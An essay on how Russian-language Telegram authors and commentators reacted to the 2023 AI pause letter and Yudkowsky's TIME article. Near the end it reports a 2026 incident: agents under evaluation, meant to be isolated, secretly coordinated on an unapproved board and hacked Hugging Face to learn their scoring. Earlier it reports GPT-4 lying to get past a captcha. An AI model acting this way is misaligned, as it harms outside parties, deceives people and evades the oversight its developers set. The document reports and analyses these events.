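# Russian-language Telegram reactions to the 2023 AI pause letter and Yudkowsky's TIME article

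## What did the pause letter and the TIME article ask for, and who answered on Telegram?

In late March 2023, two English-language texts called for a halt to training the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, proposed a pause of at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who had been warning about advanced AI for some twenty years, argued in TIME on 29 March that six months was far too little and that the work should be shut down. The two demands differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to the other. Russian-speaking writers soon joined the argument, including several who ran channels on the messaging service Telegram.

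### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit whose founders include the physicist Max Tegmark and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says that FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused non-profits. It says everyone else, including Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, first heard of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it.

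The letter is dated 22 March. It became public on the night of 29 March, as the Telegram author Denis Tulinov recalled in *Fear of the Stochastic Parrot*, a column for the Russian-language science outlet T-Invariant. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, and someone posted it on social media before the organisation was ready.

FLI asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then the newest large language model (LLM) from the San Francisco company OpenAI. An LLM is an AI system that learns to continue text by training on large amounts of it, and can then answer questions, write code or draft documents. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include all key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

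FLI's letter asked the handful of companies able to train models larger than GPT-4 to pause that training. Under its proposal, people could keep using GPT-4, OpenAI could keep improving it, and research on smaller models could continue. The headline of T-Invariant's *Letter from Billionaires* (2023), a round-up of comment on the letter, overstated the request as a call to stop artificial intelligence altogether.

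Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, a news report for Fortune, pointed out that the letter did not define a model's "power" or give a method of verification. FLI answered the first point two days later, writing that most researchers treat the total computation used in a training run as a good proxy for the resulting model's power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. It named no figure, so a laboratory that wanted to comply would still have had to guess the threshold. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote on Twitter that no pause could realistically work unless governments imposed it, which he thought would be terrible innovation policy.

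The laboratories were not supposed to sit idle. FLI wanted them to spend the six months working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, which outside specialists would audit and which should make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Research should turn towards making existing systems more accurate, easier to interpret and better aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims their makers intend. FLI also had a long list for governments:

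- regulators dedicated to AI, with the means to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power
- watermarks and other ways of telling synthetic material from real, and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification, and legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research, and institutions able to handle the economic and political disruption to come

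FLI conceded in its FAQ that nobody could build all that in six months. It hoped the pause would focus political will and give competing companies a chance to coordinate. It answered the worry that other countries would use the time to catch up by saying that six months was too short for that, and that nobody wins by being first to an uncontrollable system. It cited as a precedent the biologists who suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, agreed on rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed. The procedural parallel is fair, though the AI laboratories of 2023 were commercial rivals in a way the biologists were not.

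FLI asked whether people should let machines flood information channels with propaganda and falsehood, and whether they should automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. It also asked whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. It said "unelected tech leaders" should not make these decisions. FLI also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training, and limits on the growth of computing power, might at some point become important, and said that point had come.

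The first two questions concern models that existed in 2023 or their close successors, while the last two concern systems that nobody had built. Someone worried only about fake news could therefore sign alongside someone worried about human extinction, which probably helped FLI collect signatures. This breadth also opened the letter to criticism from people who took only the nearer dangers seriously. The linguist Emily Bender objected that the real harms had never come from AI being "too powerful", and pointed instead to concentrated power, entrenched oppression and damage to the information ecosystem. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected the letter to feed the hype and benefit the companies it was meant to restrain.

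Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day. Besides Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, they included the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who ran the AI laboratory Conjecture. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed too. He explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he wanted to alert the public to a pace of development he had not expected.

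The early signature counts disagree. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported more than 1,800 signatures by 31 March. FLI's FAQ, dated the same day, lists more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors, but FLI kept updating that page, so its figures may well be from later. Pranksters had added false names in the first hours, after which FLI tightened its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. By August 2026 the letter's page showed 31,810 signatures. Reuters also identified the Musk Foundation as a major donor to FLI, a connection that Russian critics of the letter emphasized.

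### The TIME article

Yudkowsky began by saying that he respected the people who had signed the letter and thought a six-month moratorium was better than none. He did not sign because he believed FLI had understated the danger and asked for too little to remove it.

Yudkowsky's first disagreement with FLI is about which threshold matters. FLI wrote about AI becoming competitive with humans, while Yudkowsky was concerned with what happens once AI is smarter than humans. He doubted that anyone could calculate in advance where the critical points lie, and thought a laboratory might pass one without noticing.

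He then argued that if anyone builds such a system under anything like current conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He said developers do not know how to make an AI care about human beings, and a very capable AI without that care would use the world's matter and energy for its other goals, even if it hated no one. He also thought a sufficiently intelligent AI could get a foothold in the physical world through companies that already make proteins to order from emailed DNA sequences. Yudkowsky allowed that humanity could in principle survive creating something much smarter than itself, but that would take preparation and new scientific insight, which he thought nobody had a plan to supply. OpenAI said it intended to have a future AI help solve the alignment problem, and he thought DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all.

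Yudkowsky thought six months was too short to close this gap. Getting from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than sixty years, and he thought making superhuman AI safe might reasonably take at least half as long. By safe he meant only that it would not kill literally everyone. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive the first serious failure here to learn from it.

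The argument depends mostly on that last step. The thirty years are a rough comparison, not an estimate from any model of the research. If a dangerous system were likely to fail first in a visible and survivable way, developers could correct their methods, and a temporary pause with better oversight might be enough. If there is no such warning, or if people miss it, spending six months writing protocols would not address the problem. Yudkowsky supported his view with analogies, such as a ten-year-old playing chess against a top computer program. These convey what it would be like to face a much stronger opponent, but they do little to show that the opponent will arrive suddenly or be hostile in effect.

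Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. States would shut down the large clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI. They would cap the computing power allowed for any training run and lower the cap over time as algorithms became more efficient. They would also track every GPU sold and sign agreements to stop the work from moving abroad. He was open to an exception for narrow systems in biology and biotechnology, but would drop it if it complicated matters.

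He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, other states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies would accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs.

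Some readers took this as a call for violence, or for nuclear attacks. Yudkowsky answered on Twitter. On 30 March he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, that he had been open about the downsides of his proposal so that honest opponents could argue they were too great, and that lawful force differs from violence in the ordinary sense. On 31 March he denied having proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refuse to sign. He said he had meant that states should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first.

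Yudkowsky gave the example of Britain, the United States and China coming to believe that large training runs could kill everyone, while Russia went ahead with a large GPU cluster under a nuclear threat. He argued that the allies should say plainly beforehand that they would strike, because uncertainty about such intentions is how world wars have started. He granted his critics that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them, which made his proposal extraordinary. The nearest precedent he could name was Israel's 1981 airstrike on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. He did not expect any government to adopt the plan.

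FLI wanted a few companies to delay their next models for six months while they wrote rules. Developers would build more powerful systems only once they could justify confidence in them. Yudkowsky wanted every country to stop large training runs indefinitely, and to go to war if necessary to enforce the ban. A reader can support the pause and reject the ban, or agree with Yudkowsky about the danger and think a six-month pause is pointless.

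### Telegram and the Russian-speaking authors

Much of the English-language argument took place on Twitter, where Ng, Bender and Narayanan posted their objections and Yudkowsky posted clarifications. The Russian authorities had blocked Twitter, Facebook and Instagram in March 2022, soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so readers in Russia needed software to get around the block if they wanted to follow the exchange directly. Telegram was still open to them. Its channels, one-way feeds that deliver posts to subscribers, suit writers who want to summarise a foreign debate and add an opinion.

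By then Telegram was a main source of news and comment in Russia. *What Russia reads on Telegram* (2022), by DFRLab, an American research group that studies disinformation, described it as one of the most important sources of information about the war, and found that nine of the ten most popular political channels in Russia spread pro-war Kremlin narratives. Belenko (2024), a media scholar at Novosibirsk State University, wrote that channels had been an integral part of everyday life since 2022 and had come to shape public opinion. Iskhakova's student paper on Siberian channels, *Telegram-каналы Сибирского федерального округа* (2025), cites figures from the research company Mediascope showing that Telegram reached 70% of its potential audience in an average month of 2024, second among social networks to VKontakte with 74%. All three sources deal with news, politics or the general audience.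 Channels about AI are a small part of Telegram, and their writers' views cannot be taken as those of the Russian public.

Six of those authors are:

- Igor Kotenkov, who writes the channel Сиолошная and has published an annotated walkthrough of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V4 on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- Sergey Karelov, a technology essayist, who writes Малоизвестное интересное ("Little-known and interesting").
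- Grigory Sapunov, a software engineer with a doctorate in AI and, as Manning's *Grigory Sapunov* records, co-founder and chief technology officer of the company Intento. His channel is gonzo-обзоры ML статей ("gonzo reviews of machine-learning papers"), and he also writes an English newsletter, Gonzo ML.
- Andrey Sebrant, a marketing director at the Russian search company Yandex and a professor at the Higher School of Economics, who worked in laser physics in the late 1980s, before his internet career, as Webit's *Andrey Sebrant* relates.
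- Anton Kuznetsov, of the Center for Consciousness Research at Moscow State University's philosophy faculty, who also has a Telegram channel.
- Denis Tulinov, whose channel is called "Vagus nerve" in English translation.

Sebrant, Kuznetsov and Tulinov all rejected the letter in texts that T-Invariant published. Only Sebrant's is a Telegram post, which the editors excerpted with his permission. Kuznetsov gave the outlet a comment, and Tulinov wrote a column for it. None of the three texts mentions Yudkowsky or his demand for a permanent shutdown.

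## How did Kotenkov, Karelov and Sapunov respond?

A search found no posts from March or April 2023 in which Igor Kotenkov, Sergey Karelov or Grigory Sapunov discussed the pause letter or Yudkowsky's article, but the search was incomplete, so they may well have written about both. It also found nothing later by Kotenkov or Karelov that would show what they think about AI risk now.

Slightly more evidence is available for Sapunov. Between late May and mid-October 2025, he published at least a dozen posts in *Gonzo ML*, his English newsletter, most of them reviews of machine-learning papers. None has a title about AI risk. The closest is his review, subtitled "An Evolutionary Step Towards Self-Improving AI", of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The subtitle isn't evidence that the paper worried him or that it didn't, because self-improvement matters a great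 deal to people who fear a sudden jump in AI capability but also interests researchers who don't. The lack of titles about risk isn't good evidence that he is unconcerned either, since the newsletter is mainly about technical papers.

### The TIME article in Russian

Russian readers could also find Yudkowsky's argument on popular science sites. One example is *Уничтожит ли нас искусственный интеллект и почему некоторые ученые считают, что да?* ("Will artificial intelligence destroy us, and why do some scientists think it will?") by Lyubov Sokovikova (2023), published on Hi-News.ru on 5 September 2023 and updated on 22 January 2025. Sokovikova begins by saying that people don't usually talk seriously about AI destroying humanity, then asks why Musk, Wozniak and more than a thousand experts signed the pause letter anyway. She offers the TIME article as a possible answer.

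It is odd that Sokovikova uses Yudkowsky's view to explain what worried the people who signed the letter, since she tells her readers that he didn't sign and quotes his reason. Some signatories may have shared his view, but others, such as Bengio, had different reasons. A reader who knew the letter only from this article could easily think it was mainly about extinction.

Sokovikova conveys the central claim. She explains the alignment problem correctly and reports that Yudkowsky expects extinction "by default" within years or decades because nobody can solve that problem. She also translates his prediction that everyone on Earth would die soon after someone built a too-powerful AI, but she renders his phrase "under present conditions" in TIME as "today". This small difference matters because it turns a condition about the state of the science into a date.

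Sokovikova changes Yudkowsky's demand more, writing that he wants the world to urgently "switch off all systems with AI". The shutdown he proposed would have left many smaller AI systems running. T-Invariant's headline that spring had exaggerated the pause letter in much the same way. Such exaggeration makes both demands easier to dismiss, since hardly anyone wants to switch off spam filters and machine translation.

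The article also discusses consciousness at length. Sokovikova first says there is no evidence that neural networks can become conscious and remake the world to suit themselves, and later suggests that people might not notice if an AI did become conscious. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the danger does not depend on whether AIs are conscious. An AI could be indifferent to people and very good at achieving its goals without being conscious. The lack of evidence for machine consciousness is therefore not an objection to his argument, although a reader of the Hi-News article might think it is.

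Some of her supporting evidence is weak too:

- She mentions that GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a person would help it get past a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. This did happen, during a safety test before the model's release. It shows that a model can produce a useful lie while carrying out a task, which is relevant to Yudkowsky's concern, but it says little about consciousness, which is what she uses it to discuss.
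- She says OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 paper that the model had passed the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. That paper reports results on exams and benchmarks, not a Turing test.
- She quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, as being convinced that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, would arrive in less than 20 years. In the CBS interview she links to, Hinton said more cautiously that it "may be 20 years or less".

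Sokovikova sets Yudkowsky against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in her account denies that networks like ChatGPT could ever become smarter than people. She calls the arguments on Chomsky's side numerous and convincing, but she also thinks Yudkowsky's opinion deserves attention. The two men are partly answering different questions, since Chomsky could be right about networks like ChatGPT even if Yudkowsky is right about some later system built in another way. If Chomsky is right, the case for hurrying is weaker, but that wouldn't show that anyone knows how to make a smarter system safe.

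### A channel that shares Yudkowsky's concern

A more technical version of the same worry appears on "the hard bits", a Russian-language Telegram channel about AI safety. Its posts advertise a research programme with an application deadline of 17 November 2024, an online conference on 10 and 11 January, and a hackathon from 25 January to 2 February, so they probably date from autumn 2024 to January 2025 and are not reactions from spring 2023.

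The channel's author took the name from Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky also works. Soares complained that most safety researchers work on ordinary problems they can solve and neglect the fundamental ones. According to the channel's author, there was originally a single "hard bit", known as the sharp left turn. This is the possibility that an AI system's abilities start to generalise much more widely, quickly making it competent at many things its developers never trained it to do. Its good behaviour might not generalise with them. A safety method would then have to keep working through the jump, although researchers could only have tested it on weaker systems.

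This closely matches Yudkowsky's claim that humanity won't get to learn from its first serious failure. The channel's author adds that such scenarios may sound fantastic but are quickly becoming real, and that nobody has a solution. The author also says that progress on ordinary safety problems has not carried over well to the fundamental ones.

The post gives no example of this failure to carry over, and I expect most critics would dispute this part. If AI systems improve in many small steps, researchers can test their methods on each new system and fix what breaks before the next one arrives. Work on today's models would then be the best available preparation for stronger ones, and abstract work on a jump that never comes might be wasted. Someone who expects the sharp left turn can fairly answer that we'd also see success with weaker systems before the jump, but that means experiments on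 current models can do little to settle the disagreement.

The channel also carries an English-language analysis of grants from Open Philanthropy, a large US funder, that adds figures to the complaint about neglected problems. The analyst counted $28 million of grants for technical AI safety in 2024. Of this, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they behave, leaving about $9 million for everything else. Funding outside evaluations had fallen by roughly 80% since 2022, and the analyst concluded that very few grants were directly for making systems aligned, controllable or safe.

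These figures cover one funder, not the whole field, and they don't show that evaluations are a bad use of money. A good test might reveal that a model is becoming dangerous, and governments would need something like that to enforce a limit on training. But a test does not make the model safe. The channel's author seems comfortable with both kinds of work, since another post invites readers to the evaluations hackathon and says that the author's own team is taking part.

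The channel's author jokes that many people know Yudkowsky's phrase about bombing data centres, but few know that there is a Yudkowsky chatbot whose only task is to avoid selling you computing power, and challenges readers to persuade it to sell. By then the author could assume that Russian-speaking readers would recognise the airstrike passage from a few words, though those words leave out the international agreement that the strikes were supposed to enforce. It is unclear from the joke whether the author supports the moratorium, and the posts about the hard bits call for different research priorities, not for a ban.

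The channel's author points newcomers to a list of introductory AI safety material by Pavel Komarovsky, who writes the channel RationalAnswer. Readers could also get involved. The January conference featured first projects by members of a study group and a training group, and its organisers planned to share the link in a chat called "Paperclip Minimisers", a play on the thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. The author's team also had one of the 32 projects at AI Safety Camp, the online research programme with the November deadline. The audience was probably small, since the most popular of these posts drew only about a dozen reactions.

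## Why did other Telegram authors reject the letter?

Andrey Sebrant and Anton Kuznetsov distrusted the people behind the pause letter, while Denis Tulinov thought a pause would not work whoever proposed it. Tulinov's objections are stronger, although Sebrant was right about Musk's interests in a way he could not have known.

### Who stood to gain

Sebrant told his subscribers that analysing such a letter without looking at who had started and signed it was a dead end. In the fragment that T-Invariant reprinted, he wrote that anyone who did so had swallowed the bait. He named the Musk Foundation as one of FLI's main donors and Sam Bankman-Fried as an earlier one. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was then awaiting trial for fraud. Sebrant also compared FLI's activities to cultivating a cult, but gave no example.

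Most of the post is about Musk. According to Sebrant, Musk had wanted more control over OpenAI and stopped funding it after failing to get that control. OpenAI then turned to Microsoft for money. Musk was also planning a humanoid robot that he expected to become an enormous business, but its software would depend on LLMs, a technology he no longer controlled. Sebrant suspected that many other companies feared ChatGPT and would welcome a delay too.

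The account of the quarrel holds up fairly well. *The movement to put the brakes on generative A.I. gains steam* (Mathews, 2023) described Musk as OpenAI's biggest initial donor. In March 2024, after Musk sued it, OpenAI said he had demanded majority ownership and the role of CEO, and had withheld funding during the negotiations. OpenAI was not a neutral source by then, but it published some of his emails in support.

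The donor claims need more qualification. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) writes on its *Finances* page that Musk provided seed funding for its first grant programme in AI safety, shortly after FLI was founded in 2014. Its largest donor "by far" is the programmer Vitalik Buterin, who made an unconditional gift in 2021. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, puts that gift at $665.8 million. Reuters first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor, which is close to what Sebrant wrote.

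After Buterin's gift, FLI probably did not need Musk's money in 2023. It needed little new money in 2024 either. According to an earlier version of its *Finances* page, it received $85,000 from individual and new donors that year and spent about $17 million, with the endowment covering the difference. FLI also says that it takes nothing from companies trying to build AGI, and it now names Musk's SpaceXAI among them. Bankman-Fried does not appear on either version of the page, but neither is a full list of donors, so his absence doesn't settle whether Sebrant was right about him.

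Sebrant could not cite the best evidence for his case, which journalists found only in April. Musk had incorporated an AI company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He introduced it as xAI in July, and in November it released a chatbot called Grok. A pause on models stronger than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while a newcomer caught up. Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014 and may well have meant it, but he also had a commercial interest in the pause. Tegmark told Reuters that the suggestion that Musk wanted to slow his competitors was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had played no part in drafting the letter. Musk could still have signed it for his own reasons.

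Kuznetsov thought the letter's content was of no interest and only its publication mattered. He suspected it was meant to convince the public, and through them investors, that something revolutionary was happening in AI and that the companies involved were steering humanity into the future. He compared it to a boarding party seizing power and attention, and doubted that most signatories believed what they had signed.

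Kuznetsov's theory is hard to combine with Sebrant's, because someone who wants to hold OpenAI back has little reason to launch a campaign that sends it investors. It also fits badly with the signature of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of LLMs who, Tulinov joked, had been demanding the destruction of Carthage almost daily. It would be odd for Marcus to sign an advertisement for a technology he thought people overrated. He wrote that he had not helped draft the letter and saw problems with it, but supported its call for caution.

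In May 2023, Altman, whose company Musk was supposedly trying to slow down, signed a statement on extinction risk himself (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). The statement, from the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, put the risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. T-Invariant's June 2023 essay *Fear and trembling* attributed his signing to self-interest as well. It argued that fear prolongs the hype, and that during the hype shareholders don't ask when the technology will pay for itself. It added that governments might also pay for safe AI, and would share the blame if something went wrong.

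Vladimir Gubailovsky, who has written a book on AI and the brain, saw self-interest even in people who did not sign the March letter. He thought Bill Gates and OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever were not foolish enough to chop off their own heads. Any of these explanations might be correct, but if critics can find a selfish motive for OpenAI's rival, for OpenAI's chief executive and for people who did not sign, then motives are a poor guide to whether the warning is true.

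Sebrant's story about Musk does not explain why Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed. Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier, but machines could now pass for people in conversation, and he feared that someone would use this to manipulate politics. He also feared that more powerful tools would concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, at the expense of democracy, security and competitive markets. He thought commercial rivalry since ChatGPT had rewarded less careful companies and put the field's openness at risk. He opposed the politics of some other signatories, but said that signing one letter did not commit him to their other views. He rejected much of what longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, had written about existential risk.

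Motives matter most when readers have to take a claim on trust, but even Tulinov, who rejected the letter, agreed with FLI's main factual claim that developers did not understand their own models and could not predict the next ones. Sebrant's test also applies to him, since his employer, Yandex, had released its own LLM in 2022. FLI could still be right about AI despite Musk's interests, just as Sebrant could be right about Musk despite his own.

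### Learning to swim out of water

Tulinov began his column for T-Invariant by conceding that LLMs were opaque and unreliable, and that nobody knew what properties would appear in models more powerful than GPT-4. But he argued that a pause would leave people just as ignorant. An LLM's behaviour depends in complicated ways on its size, training data and training method, so he thought researchers could not predict how a large model would behave from general principles or from experiments on smaller ones. Biologists can test some hypotheses on animals or cell cultures, but he saw no such substitute for a large model. He quoted the philosopher Artem Besedin, who said the letter's supporters were suggesting that people learn to swim without getting into the water.

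Besedin's comparison doesn't fit what FLI asked for. Researchers could have spent the six months experimenting on GPT-4, which had been out for two weeks when the letter appeared. In Besedin's terms, FLI was asking the swimmers to stay for a while at the depth they had just reached. A better objection is that outsiders could not study GPT-4 properly because, as Marcus complained, OpenAI had not published its architecture or training data. The pause would have helped them much more if OpenAI had also given them access.

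Tulinov was also too pessimistic about using small models to predict what larger ones will do. In its GPT-4 paper, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's performance on its training objective, and on part of a programming test, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It added that some other abilities remained hard to predict. For those, Tulinov may be right that someone has to build the larger model to find out.

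Even if nobody can study a new model's dangerous properties before it exists, it doesn't follow that someone should build it soon. Regulators don't let a drug company start testing on patients just because it has no suitable animal to test on. Being unable to study the model in advance gives developers more reason to prepare first, for example by agreeing on tests and on what they will do if a model fails them. How much preparation is worth the delay depends on how bad the first surprise could be. Tulinov expected nothing very terrible, and he thought that giving up useful tools would be a loss too. Learning by building is a reasonable policy for someone who expects this.

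### Would anyone have stopped?

Tulinov predicted that OpenAI would not take a break. He wrote that its next model was already in training, that GPT-4.5 and then GPT-5 would arrive in the autumn, and that Microsoft's $10 billion investment made stopping impossible. Yann LeCun, a vice president at Meta and its chief AI scientist, had not supported the letter either.

The details were wrong. In mid-April 2023, Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. *Fear and trembling* still put the release of GPT-4.5 in September and GPT-5 in January 2024 at the latest. OpenAI released the models in February and August 2025. But OpenAI was following its own timetable rather than observing a pause, and it kept building on GPT-4. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Tulinov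 was therefore right about the outcome.

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had apparently expected the same outcome. Six months after the letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that he had not thought it would stop companies from working on more powerful models. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were caught in a race, and that "no company can pause alone". When Bengio signed the letter, he said there was only a slim hope of slowing the companies.

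Tegmark nevertheless counted the letter as a success. He said it had made public worry about AI respectable, and pointed to US Senate hearings and the AI safety summit Britain was planning for November. He was judging his own campaign, and ChatGPT's popularity might have led to both events anyway. Still, if FLI mainly wanted to start a political debate, the labs' refusal to stop was a weaker objection than Tulinov supposed. Kuznetsov was partly right, since the letter was a bid for attention, but its organisers wanted that attention to lead to regulation.

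Kuznetsov claimed more broadly that FLI wanted to regulate something nobody can regulate, and that no power could stop the research. *Fear and trembling* argues that nuclear inspectors can watch uranium mines and plutonium plants, which are large enough to see from space, while an AI system may need little power in its early stages and can stay hidden. This argument is good for small systems but weaker for those in FLI's letter, because training a model beyond GPT-4 took thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. In *Import AI 421*, his newsletter on AI research, Clark described a paper from MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, on the technical tools governments would need to slow or stop AI progress. Such tools can answer the claim that regulation is impossible in principle, but governments would still have to agree to use them. Elena Bunina, a mathematician at Bar-Ilan University, told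 T-Invariant that bans push development underground, where only the harmful part continues.

Tulinov's other worry was China, which was behind the US but officially aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. He thought Chinese developers were unlikely to stop voluntarily and would see an American halt as a great gift. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system and that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. A Chinese lab a year behind would still have been behind when the pause ended, though by less. But FLI also admitted that its programme would take longer than six months, and each extension would have strengthened Tulinov's point. Chinese developers narrowed the gap anyway. By mid-2025 Clark was calling Kimi 2, a Chinese model that anyone could download, "great".

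### Were the dangers too vague?

Tulinov thought FLI had described the dangers too vaguely for anyone to drop everything. After the COVID-19 pandemic, and with new tragedies unfolding, a flood of fakes and some changes in the labour market did not seem so frightening to people. Nobody, he argued, had a realistic scenario in which LLMs enslaved humanity, and experts could not even agree on whether the models thought. Some saw sparks of general intelligence in GPT-4, while others called LLMs "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together without understanding them. Tulinov asked why anyone should fear a parrot, even a talking one. He attributed the alarm to "future shock", Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel when technology changes too fast.

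This criticism of the letter was fair. FLI asked whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation, but did not explain how that would happen. The June essay in T-Invariant made the same criticism of the extinction statement and compared the fear of AI to the earlier fear of "grey goo", runaway microscopic robots that never appeared. Its author took deepfakes more seriously, but expected people to learn to ignore cheap ones, much as they do spam.

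A concrete case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scoring them.

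The agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that had nothing to do with the test, and they worked together although their developer meant to keep them apart. They did not enslave anyone, and hacking was the skill that the evaluation was testing. It made no difference to Hugging Face whether they understood anything in the sense of the parrot debate. The attack makes it much harder to say that there is no realistic scenario for loss of control, at least on a small scale. A permanent loss of control over civilisation would take several more steps, including systems that people could not shut down afterwards.

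The incident also gives Tulinov some support. People learned how these agents behave by building and running them, as he said they would have to, and six months of discussion in 2023 probably would not have revealed this. The problem is that the experiment spread beyond the laboratory.

### Press comments from late 2026

After the break-in, some Russian experts were still giving answers much like those of 2023. The two examples here are comments to the Russian state broadcaster RT, not Telegram posts, and neither concerns the pause letter.

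Alexander Kugaevskikh, an associate professor of software engineering at ITMO University in St Petersburg, said leading developers had no serious reason to fear losing control of AI, the news site Lenta.ru reported on 2 December 2026. He argued that people could keep control of a neural network even if its reasoning became too complex for them to follow. In his view, AI remains a tool because it has no self-awareness and cannot set its own goals. He thought developers who called for a slowdown were probably trying to remove competitors through strict laws that only a few large companies could meet.

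That last suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can often afford compliance costs that would ruin small ones. But it is less convincing as an explanation of the 2026 appeal that dev.ua's *Over 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and Meta* describes. Those employees asked the US government to start an international effort to slow AI development because they feared that the automation of AI research could get out of human control. They may own shares in their companies, but they were asking for limits on their own work. As for goals, the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need self-awareness to treat breaking into another company's systems as a step towards doing well at their task.

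Igor Bederov, who chairs a council on technological crime at a Russian association for the private security industry, was more cautious. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had warned that humans might go extinct within ten years. Bederov called this one of the extreme expert estimates, not an inevitable outcome, Regions.ru reported on 28 October 2026. But he said nobody could completely rule out losing control of a system more intelligent than people, which might in theory develop goals contrary to human interests and get around its restrictions. He wanted transparency, thorough testing and a way for people to intervene, with stricter requirements for more dangerous systems, and he asked people not to forget data leaks and fraud in the meantime.
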